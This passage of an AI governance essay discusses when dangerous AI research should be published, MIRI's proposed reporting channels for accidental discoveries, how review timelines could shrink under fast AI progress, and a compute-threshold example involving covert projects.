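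Someone therefore has to recognise such a finding before it is public. *Article IX* of MIRI's text would have each country set up secure channels for researchers to report and contain discoveries they make by accident. A government that favoured openness could do the same, but it would want a narrow definition of which findings qualify and an outside check on how often officials used the channels. Otherwise, companies would soon report every profitable idea as too dangerous to publish.

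Both risks grow as AI nears dangerous capabilities, because a regulator's mistake or a leak could then do irreversible harm. Which risk grows faster depends partly on how quickly AI advances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the world could run millions of AI systems as capable as top experts for more than a few years without producing superintelligence. If events move that fast, outsiders may not have time to read the research, find the flaws and persuade anyone before the developer takes the next step. In that case, publication helps only if the developer has to wait for their review.

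The covert project's distance from the threshold also matters, and it is harder to determine. Suppose a dangerous system needs the effective compute of 10 million H100s, and a paper shows how to cut the compute required by a factor of three. A project with 1 million H100s would benefit greatly from the paper but still fall far short, while a project with 4 million would cross the threshold. Releasing the paper would be harmless in the first case and disastrous in the second, and the officials deciding whether to release it don't know how many chips the project has.
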